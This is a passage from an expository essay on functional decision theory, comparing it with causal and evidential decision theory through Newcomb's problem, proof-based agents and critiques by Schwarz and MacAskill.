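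*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) developed this approach into functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" The theory's central idea is *subjunctive dependence*, which holds between two physical systems when they compute the same function. If two working calculators on opposite sides of the world add 6288 and 1048, both show 7336, though neither affects the other. According to Levinstein and Soares in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, such systems agree for logical rather than causal reasons.

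The difference from CDT is easiest to see in a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever depends on it. CDT changes the act and follows the arrows out of it, which lead to your winnings but not to Omega's prediction. FDT changes the output of your function, and arrows lead from there to both the act and the prediction. If Omega is right 99% of the time, the expected values under FDT are:

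- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

EDT gives the same figures, but it differs from FDT about the son in Nozick's example, who fears that an academic career would be a sign of a fatal gene. The gene doesn't compute the son's decision, so it stays the same when he imagines a different output. FDT therefore lets him become a scholar and still recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

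Yudkowsky and Soares name Gary Drescher and Wolfgang Spohn, among others, as having had similar ideas earlier. In *Good and Real* (2006), Drescher argued that an act can be a means to a result that it doesn't cause. He also devised the version with transparent boxes, in which FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 even when you can see the million. Spohn, who holds that you decide before Omega predicts, still calls himself a causal decision theorist in a 2012 paper. He thinks the decision causes both the prediction and the act, so he doesn't need to appeal to logical dependence.

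Under CDT with self-locating beliefs, you influence the prediction or the real act, but not both. On the assumptions that gave one-boxing an advantage of $499,500 under that theory, the others value it differently:

| Theory | What you choose | Advantage of one box |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, sure of being real | The act at the real boxes | −$1,000 |
| CDT, unsure which you are | One act, in an unknown position | $499,500 |
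| UDT and FDT | What the function returns | $999,000 |
| Spohn's theory | The decision behind both the prediction and the act | $999,000 |

The theories also disagree about the two programs in different-colored hats. CDT has both keep the $1,000, whereas FDT has both send the million. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, you control your algorithm's output, and so your twin's, because you both run the same algorithm. FDT and UDT therefore explain a case that the self-locating account leaves out.

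### Which processes run your function

The world program assumes that Omega calls S, but a real Omega would run its own code. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), a post by the LessWrong user cousin_it, observed that your thinking and Omega's prediction are different routines, and that the argument for one-boxing needs a proof that they are identical. An agent that finds such a proof can treat Omega's routine as a call to S. But no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs always return the same values, and a human brain has no source code to compare.

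In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign where ours shows none and omits it where ours shows one. Whether the two run the same algorithm seems to depend on what people in that country mean by the sign, which is a strange thing for a rational choice to depend on.

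One reply is that the calculators do run the same algorithm in the sense that matters, since you can work out either display from the other. But this isn't enough for FDT, because you can also learn something about the son's gene from his choice of career, and under FDT he should ignore that connection. FDT's supporters need to explain why the outputs match. They can point to matching steps of deliberation if the predictor runs a full simulation, but not if it consults church membership lists, as Neal's does. In that case, the prediction looks more like the gene than like a second calculator. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody yet knows how to discover these dependencies from observation, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

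### Supposing an answer that you won't give

If S is a fixed function that returns "one box", then "S returns two boxes" is mathematically false, like "6288 + 1048 = 7337". Comparing the options therefore requires a *counterpossible*, a conditional that starts from an impossibility. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post based on his referee report for a philosophy journal, points out that in mathematics anything follows from a false statement. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, you could derive that if it recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but you could also derive that the box would contain a million dollars or a round square.

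Yudkowsky and Soares agree they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions. They regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians reason sensibly about unproved claims that may turn out to be impossible. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, treats the difficulty as one of the theory's main challenges.

Schwarz suggests supposing instead that you are the kind of agent who chooses two boxes, which is false but not impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar change, imagining that you have a different decision function. But Omega predicts the output of the function you actually have. To make the prediction match the act, you must also imagine that Omega predicted as if your actual function had behaved differently, which brings back the original difficulty.

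Programmers have made some progress with agents that are simple programs. In *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), cousin_it describes an agent that can read its own code and the world program's. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I return this action, the world returns this amount", then takes the action with the largest proven amount. In Newcomb's problem, it can prove from the world program alone that one-boxing implies $1,000,000 and two-boxing implies $1,000.

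The danger is that the agent will act on a correct but useless proof. Suppose it first proves that it will take both boxes. It can then prove "if I take one box, I get $0", because any statement that begins "if I take one box" is true when the agent doesn't take one box. It therefore takes both boxes, which makes its first proof correct. The 2010 agent avoids this only by limiting the length of its proofs, and the problem doesn't specify what the limit should be.

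*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* removes the limit by giving the agent an imaginary device that can always determine whether a proof exists. It also adds a rule, which cousin_it calls playing chicken with the universe, that the agent must immediately take any action it can prove it won't take. Suppose the agent could prove that one-boxing implies $42. It can also prove that one-boxing implies $1,000,000, so it could prove that it doesn't take one box. The rule would then make it take one box, and the proof system would have proved something false. A sound proof system therefore never proves that one-boxing implies $42, and the agent takes one box.

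This answers Schwarz's logical worry for a small, fully specified world. People can't use it as a method, since no computer can be the device. The agent also has no answer if it can't find a proof for every action, which often happens when different programs play against each other.

### When you already know what is in the box

Followers of CDT have a simpler objection, which would remain even if someone solved the problem of counterpossibles. Schwarz writes, "Nothing you can do has any effect on what's in the box." The objection is strongest when you know you are the real agent and not the simulation.

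Schwarz describes a blackmailer who will ruin you unless you pay $1. You will never face anything similar again. FDT tells you to refuse, because a reliable blackmailer rarely threatens people who would refuse. Schwarz finds this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He concedes, though, that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

Supporters of FDT reply that agents who follow it get better results. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether you would hide textbooks on the "correct" theory from a beloved daughter, in case it made her worse off. Schwarz answers that who does better depends on what you count. Among people facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better. Over a lifetime, those known to refuse may do better, but so would a follower of CDT who was proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in. You could therefore improve an agent's results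 by changing what it cares about, without changing its decision theory.

Schwarz also imagines someone who would be miserable as a parent, but whose father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, this person would probably not exist, and they value existing. FDT therefore tells them to have children and be miserable. In Dai's formulation, the father's memories make his input different from his child's, so the child's returning "no" doesn't automatically change what the father did. But a defender who relies on this must explain which differences in input matter, which is hard to do, as the numbered copies showed.

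MacAskill offers a harsher case. You must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100 and the left-hand box is free. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to predict your choice, and put a bomb in the left-hand box if she predicted that you would take the right-hand one. She errs once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted "right" and that the bomb is there. FDT recommends the left-hand box. Of the agents who always take it, one in a trillion trillion burns to death and the rest keep their $100.

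A defender may reply that you could be the simulation, for whom there is no bomb yet. Critics can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so you know you are real. UDT and FDT still recommend the left-hand box, because they evaluate the function's answer, and the simulation gives that answer whether or not it is conscious.

If the simulation is conscious, reads the same note and cares about the real person, CDT allows either policy. If you expect to take the left-hand box whenever you read this note, you are almost certainly the simulation, because a real person with that policy almost never sees the note. Taking the left-hand box then keeps the real person safe. If you expect to take the right-hand box, you are as likely to be real as simulated. You then take the right-hand box, because $100 isn't worth an even chance of burning to death.
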